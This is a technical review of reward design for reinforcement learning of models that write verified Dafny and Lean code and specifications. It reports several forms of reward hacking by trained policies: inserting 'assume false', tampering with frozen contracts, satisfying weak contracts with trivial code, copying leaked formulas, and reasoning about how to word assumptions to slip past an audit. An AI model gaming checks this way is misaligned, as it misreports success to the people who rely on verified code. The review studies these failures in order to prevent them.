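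The ranking doesn't always discourage changes to the contract, because an answer's advantage depends on the other scores in its group. Suppose instead that no answer succeeds without cheating, and two use `assume false`, scoring −2 each, while four are incomplete and two alter the contract. Each answer that alters the contract now has an advantage of +0.15, so the update makes such answers slightly more likely. Giving both kinds of cheating the same low score would prevent this, but it would also punish accidental edits severely.

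Accidental edits happen. In one logged episode, the policy was supposed to add annotations but instead rewrote a `for` loop as a `while` loop, and the audit rejected the change. Two turns later, the policy submitted an essentially empty file. Dafny reported success because the file contained nothing to prove, but the audit gave the file a score of −0.6. On the next turn, the policy restored the original program, added the missing invariant and scored 3.

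### How often the audit fired, and what training achieved

At the start of the runs on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs with contracts and proofs, the audit rejected between 10% and 45% of submissions, depending on model size. The rejection rate fell in every run, to near zero for the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters. When the same model wrote code for *SWE-Proof* (2026), the rate ended at 0.4%. SWE-Proof consists of 500 formal models of real changes to Python projects, and their specifications went through an adversarial audit before they were frozen.

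Ma and colleagues describe the starting rate as the rate at which an untrained policy rewrites a contract it was told to leave alone. That somewhat overstates deliberate tampering, because the audit also rejects changes like the rewritten loop. The rate later fell either because the policy stopped cheating, as Ma and colleagues conclude, or because it switched to tricks that the audit doesn't detect. Few such tricks could get past the comparison with the stored contract, except through the helper bodies, but more could get past the list of banned constructs.

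The policy can also search for gaps. It can run the audit on a draft, and the reply identifies the offending clause. This helps it fix honest mistakes, but it could also help it test ways around the list. After the audit caught `assume false` in one episode, part of the policy's next turn went to reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption would pass. A bad submission carries no penalty if a later one in the same episode scores higher.

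Training raised proof success against the frozen contracts. The 35B model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out DafnyBench tasks that required both code and proof, and from 67.4% to 76.7% on annotation alone. Smaller models gained 8 to 13 percentage points on code generation. The DafnyBench training also raised code generation in Verus, which the model had not seen in training, from 17.2% to 36.6%. When the task also required a patch to the real repository, the share of issues fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

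To test whether partial credit mattered, Ma and colleagues trained the same model with a binary reward of 1 for an honest full proof and 0 for anything else. The model solved 71.0% of code generation tasks with the binary reward and 93.5% with partial credit, a difference of 28 tasks out of 124. On annotation, the difference was only two tasks out of 129. A binary reward provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails, which happens more often when the policy has to write both the code and the proof. The experiment doesn't show how much the audit's penalties contributed, because answers with altered contracts or unproved assumptions also earned 0 under the binary reward.

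The final percentages are probably somewhat too high, because Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint from each run that did best on the held-out tasks. They did the same for the binary reward, so the difference between the two rewards' results is more reliable than either percentage.

A second model, the *proof specialist*, accounts for part of the result. Ma and colleagues trained it on annotation alone, then froze its weights. Each time the main policy submitted code, the specialist replaced the annotations with its own, and the episode's score was the better of the two. The specialist's version went through the same audit. The policy reached 93.5% on DafnyBench code generation with the specialist and 88.7% without it, a difference of six tasks. On SWE-Proof, it reached 100% with the specialist and 87.5% without it. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the stated test set, since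 87.5% of 109 tasks isn't a whole number. The evaluation may have covered only a subset.

Keeping the better score adds successes and also ensures that a poor suggestion cannot lower the reward. If it could, training would push the policy towards programs that the specialist can easily annotate. The policy did not seem to rely on the specialist, since it wrote an average of 7.00 lines of proof per program with the specialist and 7.11 without.

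### When the frozen contract is impossible

The policy added `assume false` because the contract could not be met. One method had to return an integer whose square lay strictly between two given bounds, for any bounds more than 2 apart, but no such integer exists for 4 and 8. The policy correctly deduced this, but had no valid way to complete the proof. It could have earned partial credit at best, but it added the assumption and scored −3.

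*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) takes a better approach. Its prover cannot change the frozen statement, but it can complete the task by proving either the statement or its negation. If it refutes a statement that was supposed to hold, it has exposed a mistake in the specification or the code, and it still earns its reward. The same outcomes can also reward the agent that writes the specifications, but this again encourages that agent to write easy statements, which separating the two roles was meant to prevent. Refutation also cannot expose a contract that is too weak, because the code satisfies it.

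### When the frozen contract is weak

Tan's first Dafny run shows what a policy does with weak contracts that it cannot edit. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fill in method bodies for programming exercises that others had translated into Dafny, with 618 exercises for training and 265 for validation. An answer earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled without verifying, and 0 if it failed to compile, changed the contract or used a banned construct.

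The mean validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. The reward includes partial credit for compiling, so it can overstate the share of answers that verified. At the best checkpoint, that share was between about 53%, if every unverified answer compiled, and about 58%, if none did.

Tan then read the answers that the system had logged at each checkpoint for five validation tasks. They had become short and repetitive. The contract for one task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative (`ensures result >= 0`). The policy met it with the single statement `result := 0;`.

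The proof is valid and the contract is unchanged, but the program doesn't solve the problem. A solver query would have exposed the weakness before training by checking whether the contract allows two different outputs for one input.

In another task, about the area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. The same file defined that function as `a * b - a - b + 1`, and the policy called it. Tan classes both this and the cowbell case as specification hacking. The cowbell program is wrong, whereas the farm program returns the right answer but the policy learned nothing about finding the formula. Marking the function as `ghost` in Dafny would let the contract use it while preventing compiled code from calling it, though the policy could still copy the formula.

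Tan defines two measures to detect this sort of problem. *Strict success* requires that the program verify, that the protected parts of the task be unchanged and that the answer contain no forbidden construct. The *hack rate* is the share of verified answers that are not strict successes. The cowbell answer meets all three conditions, so it counts as a strict success and does not raise the hack rate. Both measures detect tampering, so they miss a policy that exploits an existing weakness without tampering. Tan's chapter on training gives no figure for the hack rate.

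### Filtering the contracts before training

To fix this, Tan removed bad tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2,334 Dafny tasks from 0 to 3 on three questions: how faithfully the contract matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away (leakage), and how difficult the task was. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness, at least 1 for difficulty, and apparently at most 1 for leakage. (The thesis prints the faithfulness condition twice and omits the one for leakage.) This left 1,149 tasks. The source of the first run's exercises fared worst, keeping only 196 of its 677 tasks, although some of the rejected tasks may have been too easy.

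The same 7B model found the remaining tasks much harder. Its mean reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Part of the explanation lies in how GRPO learns. If each answer succeeds with probability p, a group of K answers contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each answer independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is 99% when p is 0.5 but only 15% when p is 0.02. Filtering out easy contracts makes success more meaningful but leaves the policy with fewer groups to learn from.

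The thesis's abstract says that training on the filtered tasks improved the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these figures come from different models and measure different things. The 9.7% is the 7B model's final mean reward with one attempt per task. Because compiling alone earns 0.1, the model could have reached that average even if no program verified. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a 30B model solved within four attempts, using the verifier's error messages between attempts. The same 30B model solved 5.4% before training, so the rise from 5.4% to 31.1% isolates the effect of its training. Tan acknowledges that the change of model and setup confounds the abstract's comparison.

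The five logged tasks prove that the policy exploited weak contracts, but they are too few to estimate how much of the rise to 0.581 came from doing so. The filter doesn't settle this either, because it changed the mix of tasks and removed easy ones along with faulty ones. It also relies on one model's judgement of what each description meant, and that model may have misread a description in the same way as whoever wrote the contract.

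## Paying for specification quality apart from proof success

A trainer can freeze a contract only if someone other than the policy has already written one. When the policy writes the contract, the reward has to depend on the contract's quality as well as on the proof, because rewarding proof success alone favours weak contracts. The trainer can add a quality score to the proof result, reward quality only after a successful proof, or reward the specification writer for quality alone.

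Most of the evidence comes from tasks where the model being trained receives finished Dafny code and adds a contract and proof annotations, so the main risk is a weak contract.

### Paying for a contract that matches a reference

Yan and colleagues compared rewards with and without a term for specification quality. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on example programs, trained them by reinforcement learning on 4,500 more, and tested them on 512 unseen programs. The simpler reward was for output that compiled and verified. The other added a *subset reward* for a contract at least as strong as a reference specification, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written and Dafny had verified.

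To judge strength, Dafny tries to prove two implications:

1. **Pre_ref ⇒ Pre_gen.** The generated contract must accept every input that the reference accepts.
2. **Pre_ref ⇒ (Post_gen ⇒ Post_ref).** On those inputs, every output that the generated postcondition allows must also satisfy the reference.

If the full contract for Max is the reference, a contract whose only clause is that no element exceeds the result fails the second check, because it allows 100 for [3,1,4,1,5]. Adding `requires a.Length > 0` makes a contract fail the first check. Neither check tests whether the code satisfies the contract. `ensures false` passes both because `false` implies everything, and only trying to verify the code reveals the problem.

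| Model | Reward | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Before reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| 3B | Proof only | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| 3B | Subset reward added | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14B | Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14B | Proof only | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14B | Subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Under the proof-only reward, the verification rate rose while the share of contracts at least as strong as the reference kept falling. Yet the table puts that share slightly above its level before reinforcement learning. The share may have risen early in training and then declined, but Yan and colleagues do not explain the difference. Strong contracts certainly became a smaller share of the verified ones. If only verified contracts count as strong, as the paper's chart of outcomes suggests, 55% of the 3B model's verified contracts were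 at least as strong as the reference before reinforcement learning, 36% after training on proofs alone and 60% with the subset reward. The subset reward lowered the 3B model's verification rate by about 10 points and raised its share of strong contracts by 14 points.

The proof-only models also padded their contracts with clauses such as `ensures -1.111 == -1.111`. In one task, the code looks for the letter p in a square grid. The reference assumes that a p is present and requires the result to be its position. The proof-only model's contract required only that each coordinate be at least -1 and less than the grid's size. The contract from the model trained with the subset reward also covered grids without a p, for which the result is (-1, -1). Yan and colleagues call this contract strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it is not, because its clauses constrain the result only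 when both coordinates are -1 or neither is. It therefore allows (-1, 3) on any grid. The reported rates don't depend on such readings, because Dafny ran the checks.

Yan and colleagues also tried removing the reward for verification and keeping those for syntax and strength. The resulting model's output verified somewhat less often than their main model's but more often than before reinforcement learning, and its contracts were about as strong. Its contracts were also more original. For over 17% of programs, at least one of 128 samples contained a postcondition that the fine-tuned model's 128 samples together did not imply, compared with about 8% for the main model. The novelty check doesn't require the new clause to be true of the code, so false clauses may account for some of the increase.

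A reference limits what the policy can learn. The subset reward is the same for a contract that barely passes both checks and one that describes the code completely. In *VeriEquivBench*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) trained a model with this kind of reward against references they knew to be incomplete. The model scored 54% on validation tasks, but almost none of its contracts were complete. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the starting model had seen only simple problems and explored too little. The reward also gave the model no additional credit for improving a contract that already beat a weak reference.

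### Scoring contracts on altered outputs

SpecRL, the method of Huang and colleagues, replaces the reference with a set of wrong answers that the contract should rule out. The trainer builds the set before training:

1. A language model proposes inputs for the method, five by default.
2. The trainer runs the method to obtain the real outputs.
3. The language model proposes three wrong outputs for each input, aimed at gaps that a weak contract might leave. The methods are deterministic, so the code can never produce these outputs.
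4. A stronger model looks for weaknesses that the tests have missed, and the trainer adds tests for them.

The training programs ended up with about 12 tests each. To score a contract, the trainer converts it into an executable condition, Pre ⇒ Post, and counts how many altered outputs make the condition false.

Huang and colleagues list four tests for Max. The altered outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3 for the array [3,1,4,1,5], and 99 for the empty array. A contract with the precondition that the array is non-empty, and the sole postcondition that no element exceeds the result, rejects only the 3. Without the precondition, and with an added requirement that the result be an element of any non-empty array, the contract rejects three of the four.

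The reward has four stages, and an answer must pass each one to reach the next:

| Stage | Payment |
|---|---|
| The trainer can extract Dafny code from the answer | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies it | 0.30 |
| The contract rejects altered outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

The two contracts for Max receive rewards of 0.625 and 0.875 if they verify. An answer receives zero reward if it adds an `assume` statement, changes the code or contains a vacuous clause.

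The method `findItem`, which reports whether a list contains an item with a given name, shows SpecRL's advantage over a reference-based reward. Two of the method's eight tests change a correct "not found" to "found", and the other six change a correct "found" to "not found". The reference specification requires only that a match exist when the result is "found", so it rejects two of the eight. A model trained with a reference-based reward wrote a specification that also requires "found" when the first item matches. This specification was stronger than the reference and already earned full reward, but it rejected only five of the eight. SpecRL's model wrote a specification that requires "found" exactly when a match exists anywhere in the list, and it rejected all eight.

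### How strong the evidence for SpecRL is

Huang and colleagues compared three versions of each model on 232 long programs, adapted from programming contests, that they had not used in training. One was the fine-tuned model that Yan and colleagues had released, with no further training. The other two started from that model and went through reinforcement learning, one with SpecRL's reward and one with a reference-based reward. The reference-based reward had the same first three stages but paid the last 0.50 for implying the reference. The results for the 7B models, averaged over eight samples per program, were:

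| Training | Verified | Altered outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.4% | 18.15% | 2.93% |
| Reference-based reward | 7.8% | 17.58% | 3.02% |
| SpecRL | 10.40% | 24.30% | 5.87% |

The rejection rate, which Huang and colleagues call completeness, is weak evidence because SpecRL trains on almost the same measure. The evaluation uses new programs but generates their tests with the same procedure as training. The score also seems to count contracts that failed to verify. Only 10.4% of SpecRL's answers verified, so verified contracts can account for at most 10.4 of its 24.3 points. The rest must come from contracts that Dafny could not prove, some of which may be false.

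The comparison with the reference is better evidence, because SpecRL's reward doesn't use the reference. SpecRL scored nearly twice as high as the reference-based version, even though that version was trained on this criterion. The numbers are small, though. If a program counts as a success when any of its eight samples passes, SpecRL succeeded on 21 programs, the reference-based version on 18 and the starting model on 15. The reference-based version may also have been a weak baseline. On 300 programs from the same source, Yan and colleagues' own 14B model improved from 4.7% to 7.7% after reinforcement learning, while the reference-based version here improved only from 2.93% to 3.02%.

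Rewarding strength also raised the verification rate. In a test with a 1.5B model, removing the last stage lowered the rejection rate from 22.24% to 19.11% and reduced the number of programs that verified. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, however, proof-only training gave the highest verification rates, probably because their programs were shorter. Yan and colleagues' programs usually had one or two functions, while Huang and colleagues' test programs averaged 5.7 methods and so had more callers whose proofs could fail because of a weak contract.

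### Why paying after a proof still favours weak contracts

SpecRL distinguishes between contracts only after they verify, so a strong contract that the policy seldom manages to prove seldom earns its quality payment. Suppose a weak contract rejects 10% of altered outputs and verifies 90% of the time, while a strong one rejects 90% and verifies 30% of the time. If both always compile, their expected rewards are:

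- Weak: 0.20 + 0.90 × (0.30 + 0.50 × 0.10) = **0.515**
- Strong: 0.20 + 0.30 × (0.30 + 0.50 × 0.90) = **0.425**

The weak contract earns more reward on average until the strong one verifies more than 42% of the time. The problem is worst early in training, when the policy is still poor at proofs. If it stops writing strong contracts at that stage, it gets no practice at proving them.

The flat reward of 0.30 for any proof causes much of the trouble. If the trainer removed it but still required a proof before rewarding quality, the expected reward would be 0.245 for the weak contract and 0.335 for the strong one. The strong contract would then need to verify only 10% of the time to match the weak one's expected reward. However, a policy that can barely prove anything would get a weaker training signal, which is the reason for rewarding progress in stages. Small stage rewards can distort training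 too. Tan found that the policy in the first Dafny run drifted towards templates that compiled without verifying, and attributed this to the partial credit for compiling.

Other ways of combining the terms have different weaknesses. The next table uses SpecRL's amounts and adds a third contract, `ensures false`, which rejects every output, even correct ones, and never verifies.

| Reward | Weak | Strong | `ensures false` |
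|---|---|---|---|
| Proof only | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Quality paid only after a proof | 0.515 | 0.425 | 0.20 |
| Proof and quality added | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Quality alone, measured by rejections | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Adding the terms makes the strong contract score higher than the weak one. But `ensures false` scores only slightly below the strong contract, and would score above it if the strong contract verified less than 17% of the time. Rewarding only rejections makes `ensures false` the highest-scoring answer.

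Huang and colleagues ran almost exactly this last experiment. When they removed the verification stage from the 1.5B model's reward, the rejection rate rose from 22.24% to 29.42%, but the verification rate fell below the 1.72% the model had before reinforcement learning. They conclude that the reward needs a proof requirement, but the experiment counts only against rewarding rejections by themselves. Their tests contain only wrong outputs, so without the proof nothing penalises a contract for rejecting right ones. A quality score that also tests right outputs might not have the same problem.

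### Conditioning the easier payment on the harder one

Adjusting the weights on two rewards can fail to balance them when one is much easier to earn. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for solving mathematics problems correctly and for staying within a length limit. A 1.5B model learned to satisfy the limit almost perfectly in about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. With a 7B model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

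Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised accuracy under GRPO from 50.2% to 53.3% on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition. It also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 2.1% to 29.2%, so the rule favours correctness, the harder goal, over brevity.

Proof is the easier goal for a policy that can weaken its own contract. The equivalent rule would reward a proof only once the contract reached a set quality, which reverses SpecRL's order. The audit in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* already does this for frozen contracts, giving the bonus for a successful proof only if the specification is intact. Suppose the trainer rewards rejections of altered outputs immediately and adds 0.30 for a proof if the contract rejects at least 80% of them. In the worked example, the weak contract would receive 0.25 and the strong one 0.74. However,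 `ensures false` would still receive 0.70, so the quality score must also penalise contracts that reject correct outputs.

Liu and colleagues identify another difficulty, which arises because GRPO adds the rewards together before comparing answers. In a group of two answers, with two rewards of 0 or 1, if one answer gets neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it gets one reward or both. Their method, GDPO, compares answers on each reward separately and then adds the results. It raised a 1.5B model's average accuracy at calling software tools from 30.18% to 32.81%, averaged over five runs.

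GDPO doesn't help when every weak contract in a group verifies and every strong one fails, which is the case that matters most here. The proof scores and quality scores are then exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every answer gets an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues use this pattern, with rewards of (1,1,0) and (0,0,1), as an example in which GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but their formula gives zero. Giving quality a larger weight than proof success solves the problem.

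### Judging the contract before trying a proof

A trainer can avoid the trade-off by settling the contract's score before the proof search begins. Where the code is trusted, or the request comes with tests, this takes three steps:

1. Collect correct input-output pairs from the trusted code or the tests, and make wrong pairs by altering the outputs.
2. Run the contract on all of them. If it rejects any correct pair, its quality score is zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of wrong pairs that it rejects.
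3. Fix the contract, search for proofs, and use the results to train only the proof writing.

`ensures false` gets no reward in step 2 because it rejects the correct input-output pairs. Step 2 also catches a precondition that excludes hard inputs, because the contract then accepts every output on those inputs, including wrong ones.

Step 3 changes the update rule given earlier, in which a single advantage multiplied the log-probabilities of both the specification s and the proof p. Each now has its own advantage:

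A_quality · ∇θ log πθ(s | x) + A_proof · ∇θ log πθ(p | x, s)

The trainer should calculate A_proof by comparing several proof attempts for the same contract. Otherwise, a good attempt at a hard contract would look worse than a poor attempt at an easy one. If one model writes both the contracts and the proofs, proof training can still influence its contracts through the shared weights. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared this arrangement with SpecRL's on the same task.

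*AuXSpec* comes closest to rewarding specification quality separately from proof success. It trains models to write each postcondition in Lean twice, once as a logical statement and once as an executable program, along with a theorem that the two agree on all valid inputs. The reward comes from running the executable version on tests. The resulting 27B model beat every frontier model in the comparison on 300 expert-reviewed problems, and beat all baselines at writing specifications for Verina, a benchmark outside its training data. Testing the executable version provides evidence about the logical statement only if the two agree. Proving that they agree can be difficult for a complicated contract, but the difficulty doesn't depend on how hard it is to verify the program being specified.

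Zeng and colleagues propose a stricter test that needs no reference. Dafny takes an arbitrary output that satisfies the contract and tries to prove that it equals the method's actual output, so a contract passes only if it fully determines the result. Only 43% of the programs in DafnyBench pass. If this test were used as a training reward, the reward would again depend on proof difficulty, because a good contract would get no reward if Dafny could not find the proof. Rewards would also be rare. When three frontier models wrote both code and contract for new, harder problems, the best passed on 2.65% with four attempts each. Many of those passes came from simplified code that did not do what the user had asked, so a contract can match its code exactly and still be useless.

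Running tests is also faster than proving. When Huang and colleagues timed ten programs, the altered-output tests took about 1 second per program to run and 7.7 seconds to check with the verifier. The difference matters because scoring answers already took up nearly half of each training step.

Mathematical statements usually have no program to run, so trainers use a language model to judge their meaning. *Mathesis* (2025) gives one point if the judge finds that a Lean statement means the same as the original problem, and another if Lean accepts its syntax and types. It doesn't attempt a proof, so the reward doesn't depend on how hard the theorem is to prove. But a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning still gets half the maximum reward. Giving the second point only when the judge accepts the meaning would prevent this.

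Rewarding specification quality separately makes training depend on the judge. *FormaRL* (2025), which combines a syntax check with a model's judgement of consistency, reports severe reward hacking when either part is missing. Models trained with a weaker judge wrote statements that passed the syntax check more often but matched the original problem less well. In a manual review of 100 samples, the model judge was not significantly more lenient than people, so the trained model had apparently not learned to fool it.

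Proof success is still worth measuring outside the reward, but a higher rate doesn't always mean better specifications. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) translated 10,000 mathematics problems into Lean, and a separate prover proved 4,940 of the statements, compared with 4,549 of a rival translator's. The extra proofs could mean fewer false statements or more easy ones. The paper also measures how often a statement is equivalent to a trusted one, which is more informative. That rate rose from 0.258 to 0.303 over 450 training steps.

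Test-based scores also limit which programs can enter training. SpecRL could use only 4,663 of the 15,906 verified programs in its main source. Most of the others had no method suitable for testing in isolation, often because their methods were inside classes, and some had contracts that could not run as code. A policy trained only on the usable programs gets little practice with contracts about objects whose state changes. The excluded programs need the slower verifier-based check or a person to grade the contract.

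## Keeping strength rewards from producing overspecification

Rewarding specification strength counteracts the drift towards weak contracts, but the reward can keep rising after the contract matches the request. Let I be the set of input-output pairs that the request allows, so that a faithful contract has ⟦S⟧ = I. A strength score derived from the code rises when the contract excludes a pair that the code cannot produce, even if the request allows that pair. The score therefore peaks at ⟦S⟧ = ⟦P⟧, where the contract restates the code's behaviour.

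### Any position will do

Suppose the request is to return any position at which x occurs in an array, and the code scans from the left and returns the first. This contract is faithful:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  requires x in a[..]
  ensures 0 <= i < a.Length && a[i] == x
```

A stricter contract adds `ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x`, which allows only the first occurrence. This clause takes almost no extra work to prove, because the proof already needs the same fact as a loop invariant to show that the loop finds x before passing the end of the array.

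Now suppose the trainer makes negative tests as SpecRL does, by altering the code's outputs:

| Array and x | Code returns | Altered outputs | Altered outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| [7,3,7], 7 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| [5,5], 5 | 0 | 1, 2, -1 | 1 |
| [4,9,2], 9 | 1 | 0, 2, 3 | none |
| [8], 8 | 0 | 1, 2, -1 | none |

The faithful contract rejects 10 of the 12 altered outputs, and the strict one rejects all 12. If both verify, SpecRL gives the faithful contract a reward of 0.92 and the strict one 1.00. GRPO magnifies this small gap because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight answers are faithful and two are strict, each strict answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each faithful one gets −0.58.

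Huang and colleagues ensure that the code never produces an altered output, but the request may still allow it.

### What overspecification costs

The strict contract rejects correct programs. If the array is sorted, someone may replace the loop with a binary search, which could return position 1 for [5,5,5]. Position 1 is a valid answer to the request, but the new code fails verification.

The clause also turns accidental behaviour into a guarantee that nobody decided to offer. Callers can now rely on getting the first position, and their proofs may break if a later version of the contract drops the clause.

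A contract can also do harm by giving away the algorithm, for example by defining the result through a function that repeats the code. During training, the policy can then copy the answer from the contract, as it did with the farm-area task in Tan's first run. The strict contract for Find does little such harm because it describes which position to return and leaves the search method open.

Some models tend to write strict contracts even without a strength reward. In their audit of CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues examined cases where the generated specification and the reference formalised different but defensible readings. With a simple prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's specification was stronger than the reference in 15 cases, weaker in 1 and neither stronger nor weaker in 6. GPT-5.4's was stronger in 4 and weaker in 12. The benchmark's human-written references were seldom too strict. Of the 80 flawed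 references, 2 contained an unneeded restriction, while 12 lacked a constraint or an edge case.

### What an equivalence score rewards

VeriEquivBench, which Zeng and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, scores whether code and contract are provably equivalent. It contains 2,389 problems, of which 2,174 come from the programming site LeetCode. Claude-4 composed the other 215 from combinations of topic, data structure and algorithm. An answer has to pass two steps:

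1. Dafny verifies the code against the contract and proves that the contract allows only one output for each input.
2. Grok-4 translates the contract into English without seeing the request, and Claude-4 judges whether the translation matches the request.

Claude-4-sonnet solved 75.81% of CloverBench, an older and easier collection, but none of the new synthetic problems in four attempts each. GPT-5 had the best score on the first step alone, the 2.65% mentioned earlier. These models are from 2025, so their scores are probably out of date. On CLEVER, the best end-to-end result rose from 1 of 161 entries in 2025 to 59 in 2026, although the later systems also had better tools and more time.

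The faithful contract for Find fails the first step because it allows two positions for [7,3,7], while the strict contract passes. Using the score as a reward would therefore push the policy towards overspecification whenever a request allows more than one answer.

A contract that copies the code does even better. Suppose it contains `ensures i == Scan(a[..], x)`, where `Scan` is a recursive version of the loop. Two outputs that both equal `Scan(a[..], x)` must equal each other, so the uniqueness proof is trivial. Zeng and colleagues barred recursive definitions from the specifications they generated for the dataset, to avoid leaking the implementation, but the prompt they print for the models under test has no such rule.

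Equivalence also does not show that the code is right. One synthetic problem is to count the ways to arrange players in a tournament bracket. A model's program returned 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n players, and its contract required the same value, using a recursive function called `exponential`. For three players this gives 4, but there are 6 ways to assign them to places, or 3 if swapping the two sides of a match makes no difference. The contract passed the first step because it exactly described what the program did, even though the program was wrong. The program also passed 85% of the accompanying model-written tests.

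The second step can catch such an error, and the judge gave this contract 5 points out of 100. But the printed explanation is about a ski resort's revenues, so it seems to belong to another problem and is poor evidence that the judge understood this one. Comparing the contract with the request also does little against leakage, because a contract that copies correct code still describes the right task.

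The same check can expose real gaps. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 expert-written programs from the DafnySynthesis collection and attributed 12 failures to ambiguous contracts. One method was supposed to find the *first* occurrence of a value, but its contract allowed any occurrence. The repair rightly added the missing condition.

Other repairs are harder to defend:

- A method that looks for the first odd number returns a flag and a position. When there is no odd number, the code happens to leave the position at the array's length. The repair makes this a guarantee, although the flag already tells the caller that the search failed.
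- For [1,1,2], a method for the second-smallest number returns 1. The original contract allowed 1 or 2, and the repair requires 1. Yet the precondition demands an element different from the minimum, which suggests that the author may have wanted 2.

In a third case, a method collects the elements that occur in only one of two arrays. The diagnosis is that the contract leaves their order open, but this misses the much larger gap that an empty list always satisfies the contract. When an equivalence check fails, a person, or at least a separate test, is therefore needed to determine whether the freedom the contract allows is a mistake.

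### How CLEVER and VERINA limit leakage

Two Lean benchmarks try to stop models from copying a solution out of the reference specification. One of them, *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), uses *non-computable* specifications, which are logical statements that Lean cannot simply run. For Fibonacci numbers, a computable specification spells out the recursive program, while the non-computable one defines a relation between n and its Fibonacci number. That relation still contains the rule that each number is the sum of the previous two, so this guard is better at preventing copying than at hiding the algorithm.

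Making a specification non-computable can weaken it. One task is to return true exactly when a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. Given a computable specification, GPT-4o copied the condition into its program and proved the program correct by unfolding definitions. Thakur and colleagues' non-computable alternative has four implications. As printed, all four require only that both conditions hold when the result is true. None requires the result to be true when both conditions hold, so a program that always returns false satisfies the specification.

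Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, wrote the reference specifications for 189 tasks so that a model could not use them directly as solutions, and at least two authors reviewed each task. In their example, which removes the element at position k from an array, the code calls a library function, while the postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, with earlier elements unchanged and later ones shifted by one place. This shows that a specification can determine the output completely without giving away the implementation.

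### Testing the contract on other correct programs

A contract that fits the request should accept every correct program, which suggests the following test:

1. Before anyone writes the contract, write at least three programs from the request alone, making different choices wherever the request leaves one open. For Find, they could search from the left, from the right and from the middle.
2. Test the programs, and have a person examine their disagreements. Some will reflect allowed choices and others will be bugs.
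3. Run the contract on the programs' outputs. If it rejects a correct output, give it no quality reward.
4. For a sample of the contracts that pass, try to verify every program in full.

On [7,3,7], the search from the right returns 2, and the strict contract fails at step 3. Running contracts on outputs takes little compute, but full verification needs separate proof annotations for each program. Sosso and colleagues report a median cost of $1.17 per Lean proof attempt with Claude. At that price, a training step with 128 tasks, eight contracts per task and three programs per contract would cost about $3,600. A failed proof may reflect a weak prover, so it should lead to a review rather than an automatic penalty.

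The test misses any accidental choice that all the programs share, and separately written programs often share choices. If one of the programs is incorrect, the test penalises contracts that rightly exclude it. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have measured how well the test works with several implementations.

Attempting a single implementation seems better at exposing contradictions and excessive demands in a specification than at exposing weakness. Claude verified code against 13 of the 17 flawed CLEVER references whose errors probably weakened them, but against only 21 of the other 64 flawed entries. Sosso and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they inferred the direction of each error from its type.

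Reading a task too literally can produce a specification that no program can satisfy. One CLEVER task is to find a root of a polynomial and return it as a rational number. Every generated specification required an exact root, but x³ + 2 has no rational root, so no program could satisfy any of them. The reference specification requires only an approximate root. Requiring at least one verified program for each specification would reject the impossible ones.

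### Taking wrong answers from the request

Negative tests cause less trouble if the trainer checks each altered output against the request before using it. The check can be a trusted contract, a small program that recognises valid answers, or a person. There are three possible results:

- If the request forbids the output, keep it as a negative test.
- If the request allows it, make it a positive test that the contract must accept.
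- If the request doesn't settle the matter, leave it out until someone does.

If the trainer deleted the two correct outputs from the table for Find instead of moving them to the positive tests, both contracts would reject all ten remaining outputs and earn the same reward. As positive tests, the two outputs count against the strict contract.

Ye and colleagues do part of this by altering each correct example to produce at least three wrong ones, or one if the output is Boolean, and confirming that the reference specification rejects them all.

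Deciding what the request allows takes the most time. Thakur and colleagues spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing it. Doing the same for SpecRL's 4,663 training and validation programs would take about 3,100 hours. Using a language model would take less human time, but it may misread the request in the same way as the policy. A weak reference labels wrong outputs as allowed, so the trainer penalises contracts that reject them.

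### Capping the reward at the reference

Another approach is to stop increasing the reward once a contract is as strong as a trusted reference. Yan and colleagues' subset reward already does this. With the faithful contract for Find as the reference, the strict one gets no extra reward, but it isn't penalized either.

To detect the excess, the trainer can check the reverse implication, that every output the reference allows also satisfies the generated contract. For Find, this fails on [7,3,7], where the reference allows position 2 but the generated contract rejects it. The trainer can then send the extra clause to a reviewer.

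Penalising every such difference automatically would be too harsh. On the 80 CLEVER entries with sound references, Claude's first two runs produced a defensible specification for 77 but a provably equivalent one for only 61. The cap also preserves the reference's weaknesses, as in SpecRL's `findItem` example. Capping therefore suits tasks with audited references. It requires two extra proof attempts per contract if the trainer checks both directions.

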